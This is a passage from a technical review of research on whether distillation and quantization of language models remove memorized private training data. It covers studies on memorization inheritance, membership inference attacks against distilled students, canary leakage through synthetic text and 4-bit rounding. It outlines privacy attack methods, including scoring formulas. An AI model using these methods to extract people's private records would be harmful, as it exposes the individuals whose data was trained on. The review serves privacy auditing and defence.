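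This happens because the teacher generates the text that the student trains on. Suppose the insurance firm prompts its teacher with the opening of each customer letter. The teacher makes up an ending for any letter it hasn't memorized, but for a memorized letter it reproduces the customer's real address and policy number, and the student trains on them. The procedure removes most private endings from the training set but keeps the ones the teacher can reproduce. It also discards the teacher's uncertainty about each token, which soft distillation would pass on. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about companies that train on a competitor's outputs, because the student is exposed to any proprietary data the teacher reproduces, most of all in hard distillation.

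At a rate of fifty passages in a million, a firm with 10,000 letters might see none. But a small model would not normally memorize these passages, and the low overall rate does not reveal them. A developer can find them only by comparing the three models passage by passage.

### Translation students that memorize more

*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) used almost the same three-model design and found that students memorize more than their baselines. Its five experiments trained translation systems in both directions between English and German (48 million sentence pairs), in both directions between English and Polish (12 million), and from French to German (14 million). The data came from WMT20, a public collection of translated sentences.

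In each case, a large teacher trained on the original sentence pairs for 300,000 steps. It then translated every source sentence by greedy decoding, and a smaller student trained on the source sentences and these translations for 100,000 steps. The baseline model was the same size as the student and trained for the same number of steps, but on the original translations.

The first measure was replication, the share of training sentences for which the model's translation exactly matches the one in the training data. From English to German, the teacher replicated 12.8%, the student 11.1% and the baseline 10.7%. Across the five experiments, the student's rate averaged 3.4% higher than the baseline's in relative terms.

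Replication is weak evidence of memorization in translation, because the source sentence largely determines the target. Any competent system will match the reference for a short, simple sentence, and the students were better translators than the baselines, so they would be expected to match more references even without memorizing them. Dankers and Raunak therefore also used a stricter measure, extractive memorization, which counts the replicated sentences that a model still produces in full after seeing at most 75% of the source. In one example, the Polish source refers to the national team of Trinidad and Tobago "in football". A model that produces "Trinidad and Tobago national football team" without seeing "in football" has supplied the sport from memory. They excluded very short sources and pairs whose source and target differed widely in length, to screen out matches that don't indicate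 memorization.

On this measure, the students' rate was on average 57% higher than the baselines'. From English to German, the teacher had memorized about 36,000 sentences, the student 22,000 and the baseline 12,000. The student memorized more than the baseline even though the baseline had trained on all the original translations. The student had trained on the teacher's output, which matched the original for only 18.4% of the sentences on average.

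The students also memorized text that the teacher had written. In one case the source ended with the name of a website, and the student added that name to its translation even when the source was cut off before it, while the teacher did not. Sentences memorized from the teacher's translations rather than the original ones made up 59% of what the students had extractively memorized. A test that checks only for the original wording would miss these sentences, even when the teacher's version contains the same private detail.

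The extra memorization was not concentrated in the most unusual sentences. Dankers and Raunak estimated how much training on each pair raises the probability a model assigns to its translation. Students replicated the pairs with the largest increases less often than other pairs, probably because such pairs take more capacity to learn. They also replicated almost none of the translations about which the teacher had been least confident. Borkar and colleagues similarly found that students learn what their teachers predict confidently.

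### Comparing the conflicting results

A smaller study helps narrow down the cause of the conflict. In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 instructions and responses from a public dataset called Dolly. He then distilled it into three smaller versions of GPT-2 and counted how many of 3,000 training responses each model reproduced exactly, using a 50-token window. The table compares his results with those of the other two studies.

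| Study and measure | Teacher | Same-size baseline | Soft-distilled student | Hard-distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar and colleagues: web passages completed | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Singh: responses reproduced, 760M student | 65.4% | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% |
| Singh: responses reproduced, 360M student | 65.4% | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| Singh: responses reproduced, 120M student | 65.4% | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
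| Dankers and Raunak: English–German translations replicated | 12.8% | 10.7% | not tested | 11.1% |
| Dankers and Raunak: English–German translations extractively memorized | 36,000 | 12,000 | not tested | 22,000 |

In both of the larger studies, hard distillation passed some of the teacher's memorized text to the student. Their results conflict on whether the student memorized more or less text in total than the baseline.

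The choice between soft and hard distillation does not explain that disagreement. Dankers and Raunak tested only hard distillation, but the hard-distilled students in the other two studies reproduced less training text than their baselines.

The amount of original text that reached the student seems a more promising explanation, though Singh's results count against it as the main cause. The translation teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original targets, while Pythia 12B reproduced 0.33% of the web passages, so the translation students had far more original text to learn from. But Singh's teacher reproduced 65% of the responses, more than either of the others, and his hard-distilled students still recited much less than the baselines.

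The length of the test probably matters more. To pass a 50-token test, a model must get 50 tokens in a row right. If it is right 98% of the time, independently at each step, it will pass 36% of the time, but it will correctly complete the last five tokens of a sentence 90% of the time. Distillation may therefore weaken memorization enough that a model fails long tests but still passes short ones. A translation student also has most of the source sentence as input, which makes the target much easier to predict. For a firm worried about names and policy numbers, the short test may be more relevant.

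Translation quality may also be a factor. A better translator is better at guessing how a sentence ends, so some of the students' extra extractive memorization could be skilled prediction. But the improvement in translation quality was modest and seems too small to account for a 57% increase. Another possible factor is that the translation models were trained from scratch, while Singh's study and the main experiment of Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

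Decoding settings also affect the result. Dankers and Raunak repeated some experiments with beam search, in which the teacher keeps several candidate translations and chooses the best. Wider beams tended to reduce the student's extractive memorization. The English–German student fell slightly below its baseline with beams of two and five, while the French–German student stayed above its baseline at every width. Since changing the decoding method can turn an increase in memorization into a decrease for one language pair, the 57% figure can't be assumed to hold for all hard distillation.

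They also tried to correct the teacher before it generated the training text, by fine-tuning it for 200 steps on 500,000 sentence pairs that it already translated confidently and almost exactly. Students of the fine-tuned teacher had 24% less extractive memorization on average, but the reduction varied widely between language pairs, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

Singh's figures call for caution because they come from a single small dataset and the benefit varies widely with model size. Soft distillation cut recitation by two thirds in the 360M student but by only a tenth in the 760M student, which still reproduced 47% of its training responses. Exact matching may also overstate the improvement. The hard-distilled 120M student reproduced far fewer responses exactly than its baseline did, but its outputs shared more words with the training responses (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75, against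 0.67 for the baseline).

The lowest rates in Singh's study, between 6% and 9%, came from soft distillation with the KL divergence reversed. The usual loss, KL(teacher ‖ student), penalizes the student for missing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. The reversed loss, KL(student ‖ teacher), penalizes it for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, so a small student can leave out parts of the teacher's behaviour that it lacks the capacity to learn. Singh did not train a same-size baseline on any other dataset, so it is unclear whether this advantage extends beyond this one.

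A firm that fine-tunes a language model on long documents is closer to the cases studied by Borkar and colleagues and by Singh, so distillation will probably reduce total recitation. A firm has more reason to worry about the translation result if its records are short or its prompts contain most of the answer.

### What developers report

Google distils many of its openly released Gemma models and has published memorization rates for several generations. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the newest generation, gives no such rate. It describes the pre-training as similar to Gemma 3's and says Google filtered the data to reduce the risk of recitation.

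*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the last detailed figures for a distilled Gemma family. Google trained all four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, with a form of soft distillation that samples 256 possible next tokens at each position according to the teacher's probabilities. It then ran the 50-token test on a large sample of the training data. The Gemma 3 models reproduced much less of the text than any earlier Gemma or Gemini model in the comparison. Google's automatic scanner found no personal information in the reproduced text.

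Distillation may not explain the drop, because Google changed much else between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It added images and more multilingual text, used a different tokenizer, reweighted the data by quality and altered the attention layers. Any of these could change how often a passage appears in training or how well the model retains it. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline across Gemma generations to changes in architecture and training recipe, without singling out distillation. It also reports no memorization in a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, even though that model used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

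Comparisons within a generation have the same problem. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorization rate, which is surprising given how strongly size usually affects memorization. But Google trained them on 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively, and distilled all three. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes 2- and 9-billion-parameter models trained with a teacher and a 27-billion-parameter model trained without one. The undistilled model was also the largest and trained on the most text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation. Rates were also below 0.1%, so small differences in the sampled text could matter.

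Google's later models produce far more near matches for each exact match, but distillation probably doesn't explain a shift this large. In Gemma 3, near matches, which differ from the original by at most 10% of the text, were about 24 times as common as exact ones. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the ratio was 1.5 for the first Gemma models and 14 for Gemini 1.5, whose training also used distillation. Distillation might raise the ratio if students remember the gist of a passage but lose its exact wording. In the controlled experiment by Borkar and colleagues, however, the ratio hardly changed, from 0.65 in the baseline to 0.71 in the student, though they defined a near match differently.

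Isolating the effect of distillation on memorization would require comparing a distilled model with one of the same size trained on the same tokens without a teacher. For *Gemma 2*, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once from scratch and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the model trained from scratch averaged 60.3. The comparison doesn't include a memorization rate for either model.

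## Distilling on other text

If the insurance firm distils its teacher on public text, the student never processes a customer's letter. It can learn about the letters only through the teacher's outputs on other text, and by the data processing inequality no attack on the student can beat the best attack on the teacher. This is the strongest case for the claim that distillation removes private data, but researchers have shown that an attacker can often tell from such a student which private records its teacher trained on. The evidence that these students can reproduce the records is much weaker.

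### Attacking the teacher's data through the student

Several proposals for protecting the privacy of training data had relied on distillation. Jagielski and colleagues tested that protection in 2023 on photographs (CIFAR-10), two tabular datasets (Purchase100 and Texas100) and Wikipedia text (WikiText-103). For each dataset, the teacher and the student trained on separate records from the same source. The text models were tiny, four-layer versions of GPT-2.

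Their attack adapts LiRA, which fits one bell curve to the scores of shadow models trained with a record and another to the scores of models trained without it. The ratio of the two curves' heights at the released model's score shows which case is more likely. The attack uses the logit as its score, which is the raw number a model gives the record's correct answer.

When attacking a distilled model, the attacker can train shadow models to imitate either the teacher or the student. In the transfer form of the attack, they imitate the teacher, and the attacker applies the bell curves fitted to these shadow teachers to the real student without distilling anything. This works only as far as the student's scores resemble its teacher's. In the end-to-end form, the attacker distils every shadow teacher into a shadow student and fits the curves to those students. This accounts for whatever distillation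 loses, but the attacker must know which data the real student trained on. A firm may well have announced this if it distilled on a well-known public corpus.

Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy and its true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, but it protected some records much more than others. On each dataset, the end-to-end attack on the student classified a large fraction of the teacher's records about as well as the original attack on the teacher did. Records exposed in the teacher also tended to be exposed in the student.

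Jagielski and colleagues report that for 5% of records the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase100 and 4 on Texas100. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because a record that the attack classified correctly only 52% of the time can lose just two points before the attack is no better than guessing. Their record-by-record comparison is better evidence, and they conclude from it that distillation often gives the most vulnerable records very little protection. If the attack's average accuracy on the firm's letters fell from 60% to 53% but stayed at 90% for one unusual letter, the average would reflect the risk to most customers but greatly understate the risk to the customer who wrote that letter.

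### The teacher's answers on unrelated inputs

Jagielski and colleagues wanted to find out how membership information could pass through records the teacher never trained on, so they built an attack that uses only the teacher's answers on the student's inputs. For each private record, the attacker compares how shadow teachers trained with and without it respond to each of those inputs. The comparison gives a likelihood ratio for each input, and the attacker multiplies these ratios together.

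In this simple form the attack did no better than guessing, because most inputs carry no information about a given record. Two changes made it work. First, the attacker scores each of the teacher's answers by the private record's label. If the record is a photograph of a bird, the attacker measures how strongly the teacher's answer for each of the other photographs favored "bird". Second, the attacker keeps only the ten inputs on which the two groups of shadow teachers differ most. On CIFAR-10, the improved attack identified 0.1% of the private images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, ten times the rate of guessing.

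Using the answers on ten other images, the attack correctly determined 73% of the time whether a private image of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training data. Only two of the ten images were birds. The others had similar red colours, and a teacher trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. Similarly, training the firm's teacher on a letter about a rare kind of claim might change its outputs on public passages that share the letter's unusual wording. But this attack needed 4,000 shadow models, and Jagielski and colleagues left out the text dataset because it would have taken too much compute. They showed the mechanism only for images and tables.

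The attack on the student worked better than the attack on the teacher's answers, even though the student learned everything it knew about the private records from those answers. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training interpolates between the answers. If so, traces of a private record spread across the teacher's answers to many inputs would combine in the student's response to that record, and an attacker could read them with a single query. The result may also depend on which attacks were compared. The attack on the answers used only ten of more than 14,000, and a better one might work as well as the attack on the student.

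Near-duplicates make the leak worse. The team had removed CIFAR-10's 5,275 near-duplicates for the main experiments. When the team put them back, the attack on the teacher's answers became clearly more accurate for private images that had a near-copy among the student's inputs. The teacher gives nearly the same answer for a near-copy as for the private record. A firm can therefore lower the risk by finding and removing text in its public corpus that resembles its letters, such as complaints that customers also posted online, though the parrot result shows that some leakage can remain.

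An attacker who can add records to the teacher's training data, for example by writing to a firm that trains on incoming letters, can also increase the leak. As mislabelled copies of a private image made that image easier to detect in the teacher, its exposure through the teacher's answers also rose.

This protection does not cover the records the student itself trains on. If the firm instead distilled a public teacher on its private letters, those letters would be exposed much as they would be in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with only similar data and no access to the real teacher could identify up to 1% of the student's training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

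### Six distillation methods for language models

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on larger language models. They split 11,000 training examples from Dolly, the collection of instructions and responses that Singh used, into a private half for the teacher and a public half for the student. The teachers were GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), OPT-2.7B and LLaMA-2 7B, and the students ranged from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They compared six distillation methods, which differ in the loss and the text the student trains on.

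| Method | Text the student trains on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| KD (soft distillation) | Public examples | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
| SeqKD (hard distillation) | The teacher's responses to public prompts | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
| ImitKD | The student's own responses to public prompts | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
| GKD | Public examples | A weighted average of both directions |
| MiniLLM | Public examples and the student's responses | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
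| DistiLLM | Public examples and a varying share of the student's responses | KL(student ‖ a blend of teacher and student) |

The attacks had to separate 1,000 private examples from 1,000 that no model had trained on. Both groups were random samples from a dataset that Databricks employees wrote within about two months, so an attack could not succeed by detecting a difference in date or style.

The best attacks reached AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98 against the teachers. The highest AUC against the students varied by distillation method, from 0.64 for GKD to 0.83 for ImitKD. No method brought every attack close to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The strongest attacks compared the student's loss on a record with a separate reference model's loss, which corrects for text that is easy for any model to predict.

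At a low false-positive rate, though, the seven attacks could confidently pick out many individual training records from the teachers but hardly any from the students. At 1% false positives, their average true-positive rate was about 18% on the GPT-2 teacher and 37% on the OPT teacher, and only about 1.6% and 1.8% on their students. Random guessing would give 1%. However, unlike those of Jagielski and colleagues, these attacks didn't use shadow models trained with and without each record, so they may have been too weak to find the records that remained exposed.

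Students trained with the usual loss, KL(teacher ‖ student), leaked the most, with an AUC of 0.76 for a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 student. Students trained with the reversed loss, KL(student ‖ teacher), leaked the least, and those trained with the average of the two fell in between. Singh also found the least recitation with the reversed loss, although his students trained on the teacher's own data. The same explanation may apply here, since a small student trained with the reversed loss can leave out traces of private records.

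The leak increased as Zhang and colleagues replaced the public training examples with the student's own responses. The AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on the GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 on a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student. They suggest that some of the generated text resembles the private records, but did not test this.

Hard distillation was the most exposed method at low false-positive rates. On the OPT students, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives was 67% higher for hard distillation than for the other methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher repeating private sentences in its responses, which the student then trains on directly.

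Smaller students leaked somewhat less, but their quality fell by a similar amount. Compared with the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, the AUC was 7% lower at 300 million parameters and 11% lower at 100 million. The largest of these students kept 98% of the teacher's score on language tasks, and the smallest kept 83%.

### Whether the students recite private text

Zhang and colleagues also tested for verbatim recitation, and their summary of the result is that students memorize 11.35% of the samples their teachers memorize. In their detailed analysis, however, the figure is the share of samples for which the teacher and the student reproduced the same number of tokens from the private response, out of 32. That would include a sample for which both models reproduced only the same five tokens.

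The more serious problem is that the team did not measure how much of the same text a model would reproduce if neither it nor its teacher had trained on the private half. That amount could be large, because some Dolly tasks supply a passage and ask a question about it, or list items to sort into categories, so the prompt already contains much of the correct response. A student that has learned the format from 5,500 similar public examples could complete many of these tasks without any private information.

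The results for individual tasks support this explanation. Recitation was highest for classification and for questions about a supplied passage. Membership inference was weak on those tasks, with AUCs below 0.60 for classification, but reached AUCs of almost 0.90 on creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, where the prompt determines much less of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memorization and membership are different risks, but it is equally plausible that the recitation test was mostly measuring predictable answers.

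No one has compared these students with one whose teacher never trained on the private half, so the 11.35% is not yet evidence that a student reproduces records it never processed.

### When only the teacher sees the private answers

In on-policy distillation, the approach behind DP-OPD, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for text the student itself has written. Some developers also show the teacher a reference answer that they withhold from the student. For example, a hospital could show the student only the description of a case and show the teacher both the description and the clinician's confidential note.

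Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested whether an attacker who already has a full record, prompt and answer, can tell if the developer used it. They trained 15 students, using five models on mathematics, medical questions and programming, and tested each on 512 used and 512 unused records. Existing attacks mostly failed, with an average AUC of 0.614 even when the team picked the best attack for each student. Most of these attacks measure the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, but this kind of training does not push the student to produce that answer.

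Their own attack, called Leaky, looks at what the student writes. The attacker gives the student the prompt and the reference answer and samples eight responses. The attacker then removes the reference answer and scores every token of those responses with the student and with eight reference models trained without the record:

gap = log P_student(token) − the highest log P_reference(token).

A positive gap means that the student assigns the token a higher probability than every reference model does. In one mathematics student model, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, so a plain average would hide the signal. Leaky counts positive gaps in full and multiplies negative ones by a small constant before averaging.

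The average AUC rose to 0.875. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified between 21% and 74% of the training records, depending on the student. When the team applied the older attacks to the same sampled responses, the best one had an average AUC of 0.826, so most of the improvement comes from examining the student's own text. An audit that measures only the loss on stored answers could pass a student that leaks heavily. Zhang and colleagues may have found low true-positive rates for the same reason, since their attacks also scored fixed text.

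Hiding the token probabilities does not stop the attack. A version that uses only the text the student returns had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.85.

The students in this experiment did train on the prompts of the private records, and the results don't separate what leaked through the prompts from what leaked through the hidden answers. The attacker also knows the student's starting model, the teacher and the training settings, and has similar data for the reference models. The attack was less effective but still worked when Lu and colleagues trained the reference models for the mathematics students on a different public dataset, with AUCs falling from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88.

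Differentially private training stopped the attack but also removed most of the benefit of distillation. With ε of about 8, the attack's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51. The student's gain on a mathematics competition fell from 5.0 percentage points to 1.7, and its gain on medical questions fell from 4.0 points to almost nothing. Training only a small adapter, without added noise, kept more of the gains but was a partial defence, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.79.

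### Public teacher and student pairs

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) tested attacks on 12 pairs of already released teacher and student models, including BERT and DistilBERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, and several Llama and Gemma models. The attacks' overall accuracy did not differ consistently between teachers and students, though seven of the ten statistically significant differences favoured the teacher. The team concluded that teachers protect their training data better and that distillation may weaken privacy.

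The choice of outside records undermines this conclusion. For BERT, the training records came from a collection of books, and the outside records came from a set of instructions published in May 2024, years after BERT's release. Because the two groups differ in subject, format and date, even a model trained on neither would have a lower loss on one group than the other, and a loss attack would treat that difference as evidence of membership.

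The accuracies suggest that this happened. On an equal mix of training and outside records, guessing is right 50% of the time, but the loss attack was right only 10.3% of the time on BERT and 5.9% on DistilBERT. Reversing every prediction on DistilBERT would make the attack right 94% of the time, so it separated the two groups well but swapped their labels. It was probably detecting the difference between books and instructions. For the Llama models, the training and outside records came from the same collection of scientific papers, and every accuracy was between 49% and 53%, close to guessing.

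The claim that teachers protect training records better than their students do has another explanation. Cui and colleagues applied the same randomly chosen threshold to each teacher and its student. With Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the student, the loss attack classified 30.7% of the records differently for the two models, and every change was from "outside" for the teacher to "training" for the student. About 53% of those records were training records, roughly what chance would give. The attack found more training records in the student because it labeled more records as "training", whether or not they were.

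The study also counts all of the teacher's training data as the student's, regardless of which text the student trained on. It therefore could not isolate the effect of distilling on other text, even if the records from outside the training data were a fair comparison. It proposes five changes to the student that lower attack accuracy, such as a simpler activation function, but those results depend on the same comparisons and are equally hard to interpret.

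### Memorized facts in soft labels

Membership is a single bit of information about a record. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed that under favourable conditions a student can also learn the content of a record it never processed.

In one experiment, a GPT-2 teacher was trained on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a label drawn at random from 1,000 classes. Because the labels were random, the teacher could learn them only by memorizing. A student with the same architecture was then trained on some of the sequences, using the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 classes as soft labels. The student was tested on the remaining sequences, which it had never seen.

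| Share of the sequences the student trained on | Correct labels on the remaining sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher has d weights and classifies a record x by the sign of the weighted sum z = w · x. A hard label reveals only that sign, but a soft label reveals z itself, which gives the student one linear equation in the d unknown weights. With d independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and then answer every input as the teacher would, including records that only the teacher memorized.

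The student can recover labels for records it never received while the teacher is still memorizing perfectly. A teacher of this kind can memorize random labels for up to about 2d records. With d = 1,600, a student that receives 80% of the records has d equations once there are 2,000 records in total, well below the teacher's limit of about 3,200. In simulations, the student's accuracy on the remaining 20% passed 99% at about 2,000 total records.

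Behrens and Zdeborová found the same effect in a small transformer that had memorized 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic without learning the rule. Its students could answer every memorized sum that the experimenters withheld from them. They did no better than the teacher on sums outside the teacher's training data, so they had acquired its memorized answers without learning the rule.

These conditions are much more favourable to the attacker than ordinary distillation on public text. The student was as large as the teacher, its inputs were the rest of the teacher's private dataset, and it received the entire probability distribution. The leak shrank when the experimenters set the smallest probabilities in each label to zero, so a developer who passes on only the most probable tokens may leak less. Even in the GPT-2 experiment, the tester had to supply the exact sequence to recover its label.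 The equivalent risk for the firm is that someone who knows the opening of a letter could learn one fact about it. Nobody has measured that risk for a realistic language model distilled on unrelated text.

### Generated text as the carrier

In hard distillation, the student learns from the teacher only through generated text, so the risk depends on how much private material that text repeats. *Extracting alignment data in open models* examined this with OLMo 2, whose developers have published the examples they used to teach it to follow instructions. The team prompted the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and much of the output closely resembled the published examples.

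Exact and near-exact matching found almost none of this memorization. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic question and its worked solution, but with different wrong options. The two texts were 70% similar when compared character by character, too low to count as a near match. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning, scored their similarity at 0.986 out of 1. The team estimated that string matching undercounts this kind of memorization by at least a factor of ten.

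They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 generated examples instead of the originals. The resulting model scored close to one trained on the real data on most of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (60.5% against 61.2%). It was clearly worse at following precise formatting instructions (50% against 66%). This is a substantial leak for a company that regards its training examples as a trade secret.

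Embedding similarity is weaker evidence about personal data. Two letters can have nearly the same meaning and differ only in the private details, the name and policy number. The embedding score would be high for both a real letter and a harmless imitation of it. A firm could use this method to find generated passages that deserve a closer look, but it would then have to check the names and numbers separately.

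Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much synthetic text reveals about individual training records. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews or news articles, had it generate a synthetic dataset of the same size, and assumed an attacker who saw only the synthetic text. The training data included about half of a set of 1,000 canaries, each repeated 12 times, and the attacker had to identify which canaries were included.

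The best attack was very simple. It counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how probable each canary is:

P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + vocabulary size).

The attacker multiplies these probabilities along the canary and divides the product by its average over four reference runs. For canaries from the same source as the rest of the data, the AUC was 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the news, compared with 0.91 and 0.99 for attacks on the fine-tuned model. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the model.

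The synthetic text contained almost no long copies of training text. In a test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 of a canary's two-word sequences appeared in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that canary, and 28.0 when it had not. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. The signal that a canary was in the training data comes from slight changes in how often words occur together, which neither a reader nor a search for copied passages would detect.

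The word-pair counter is a crude student, since it was trained only on text the teacher generated. If it can pick up some signal of which texts were in the teacher's training data, a full language model trained on the same generated text could too, although Meeus and colleagues did not train one.

They also found that strange canaries, such as strings of random words, are the easiest to detect in a model but the hardest to detect in its synthetic text, because a model prompted for film reviews is unlikely to produce them. A firm that planted only random strings could therefore find no trace of them and wrongly conclude that its generated text was safe. In the film review tests, the canaries that were easiest to detect in the synthetic text began like an ordinary review and ended unusually. Detection of these canaries reached an AUC of 0.76. Real letters often follow the same pattern, with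 a standard opening followed by details specific to one person.

### The disagreement over temperature

The temperature used in distillation controls how much of the teacher's uncertainty reaches the student, and studies disagree about whether higher or lower temperatures are safer. Borkar and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced how much training text the student reproduced. Jagielski and colleagues found the opposite for membership inference on CIFAR-10. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell to about a quarter, with little change in the student's accuracy. Behrens and Zdeborová also found more leakage at high temperatures, and at 0.1 their students trained on arithmetic learned nothing specific to the teacher.

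A high distillation temperature may affect recitation and membership leakage differently because they depend on different parts of the teacher's output. Recitation depends on the student ranking the exact next token first at every step, and a high temperature weakens the training signal for that token. Evidence of membership can appear anywhere in the distribution, including in the probabilities of unlikely answers. A high temperature makes those small differences larger, so the student learns them better.

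The experiments also differ in what the student trained on. In the study by Borkar and colleagues, the students trained on the private text itself, where a low temperature makes soft distillation almost the same as training on the original words. In the other two studies, the student's data did not include the tested records, so a low temperature removed most of the information about them that could have reached the student. Nobody has measured extraction and membership on the same students while varying both the temperature and the text, so it is unclear which of these differences explains the reversal.

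The relationship can't hold at every temperature, because as the temperature rises without limit, the soft labels become uniform and carry no information. An earlier study by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that high temperatures reduced membership leakage, but Jagielski and colleagues suspect this was because temperatures of up to 10 also made the student less accurate. A firm that distils on public text has more to gain from a low temperature, since membership leakage is the better-documented risk there. If the student also trains on the letters, lowering the temperature could increase recitation.

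## Quantization and verbatim extraction

A quantized model is the same network that was trained on the private records, with its weights rounded to lower precision. It can still reproduce a memorized passage unless the rounding disrupts it. Rounding to 8 bits preserves almost all memorized text, but rounding to 4 bits removes from less than a fifth of it to all of it, depending on the rounding method and how the model learned the text.

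Most of the direct evidence comes from two studies. Sasi studied text that models had memorized during their original training. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, planted invented records in fine-tuning data, a setup closer to the insurance firm's situation.

### How 4-bit rounding works

To keep the 16 levels of a 4-bit code close together, a quantizer usually gives each small block of weights, often 32 to 128 of them, its own scale. Round-to-nearest spaces the levels evenly. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it as

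rounded weight = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N − 1)

and N is the number of bits. Take a block of four weights: −0.80, 0.34, 0.12 and −0.04. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10, so the weights become −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. At 8 bits, Δ is 16 times smaller and no weight moves by more than about 0.003.

The weights of a trained network mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives NF4 16 fixed levels that are closer together near zero and further apart at the extremes. In this example, NF4 approximates all three of the smaller weights more closely than round-to-nearest does.

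| Original weight | Round-to-nearest | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.353 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.129 |
| −0.04 | 0 | −0.073 |

Q4_K_M is a format from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. As Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, the format groups weights into super-blocks of 256 and divides each into smaller groups with their own scale and offset. It also stores many of those scales and offsets in a few bits. They bring the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. Like round-to-nearest and NF4, Q4_K_M needs no calibration corpus.

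AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) does need a calibration text. It runs the text through the model, measures the size of each input to a layer, and scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs before rounding. It then divides those inputs by the same factor, so the result stays the same apart from rounding. If the −0.04 in the example multiplies a large input, AWQ might double it to −0.08, which rounds to −0.10, and halve the input. The weight then acts like −0.05 instead of being rounded to zero. When Lin and colleagues rounded a model with 6.7 billion parameters to 3 bits, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels cut its perplexity from 23.5 to 11.9, close to the original model's 10.9.

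GPTQ also uses a calibration corpus, but it rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. Suppose the weights 0.34 and 0.12 always receive the same input and are rounded to the nearest tenth. Rounding the first to 0.30 loses 0.04, so GPTQ adds 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.16 and rounds to 0.20. The pair now sums to 0.50, which is closer to the original 0.46 than the 0.40 that plain rounding gives. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, calibrated on 128 passages of general web text. At 4 bits, their method raised the perplexity of a 175-billion-parameter model from 8.34 to 8.37, while round-to-nearest raised it to 10.54.

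Sasi tested round-to-nearest and NF4, and Kapelinski and Kreutz tested Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ. No 4-bit method appears in both studies.

### Text memorized in original training

Each Pythia model has a published list of 64-token training sequences that it is known to reproduce. Sasi sampled these lists for the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of each sequence and checked whether it reproduced the other 32 exactly. The five main precisions were 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit, NF4 and FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. Sasi also wrote an independent round-to-nearest quantizer to check that the results did not depend on one software library. The table gives the share of sequences that each model completed, with its perplexity on other text from the same corpus in brackets.

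| Format | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (32-bit; 16-bit for 1B) | 75.6% (12.27) | 83.4% (8.88) | 83.0% (7.58) |
| 8-bit | 73.4% (12.48) | 81.0% (8.98) | 82.6% (7.60) |
| NF4 | 29.4% (17.33) | 22.8% (15.35) | 59.6% (7.90) |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | not reported | 17.6% (18.49) | 49.8% (8.32) |
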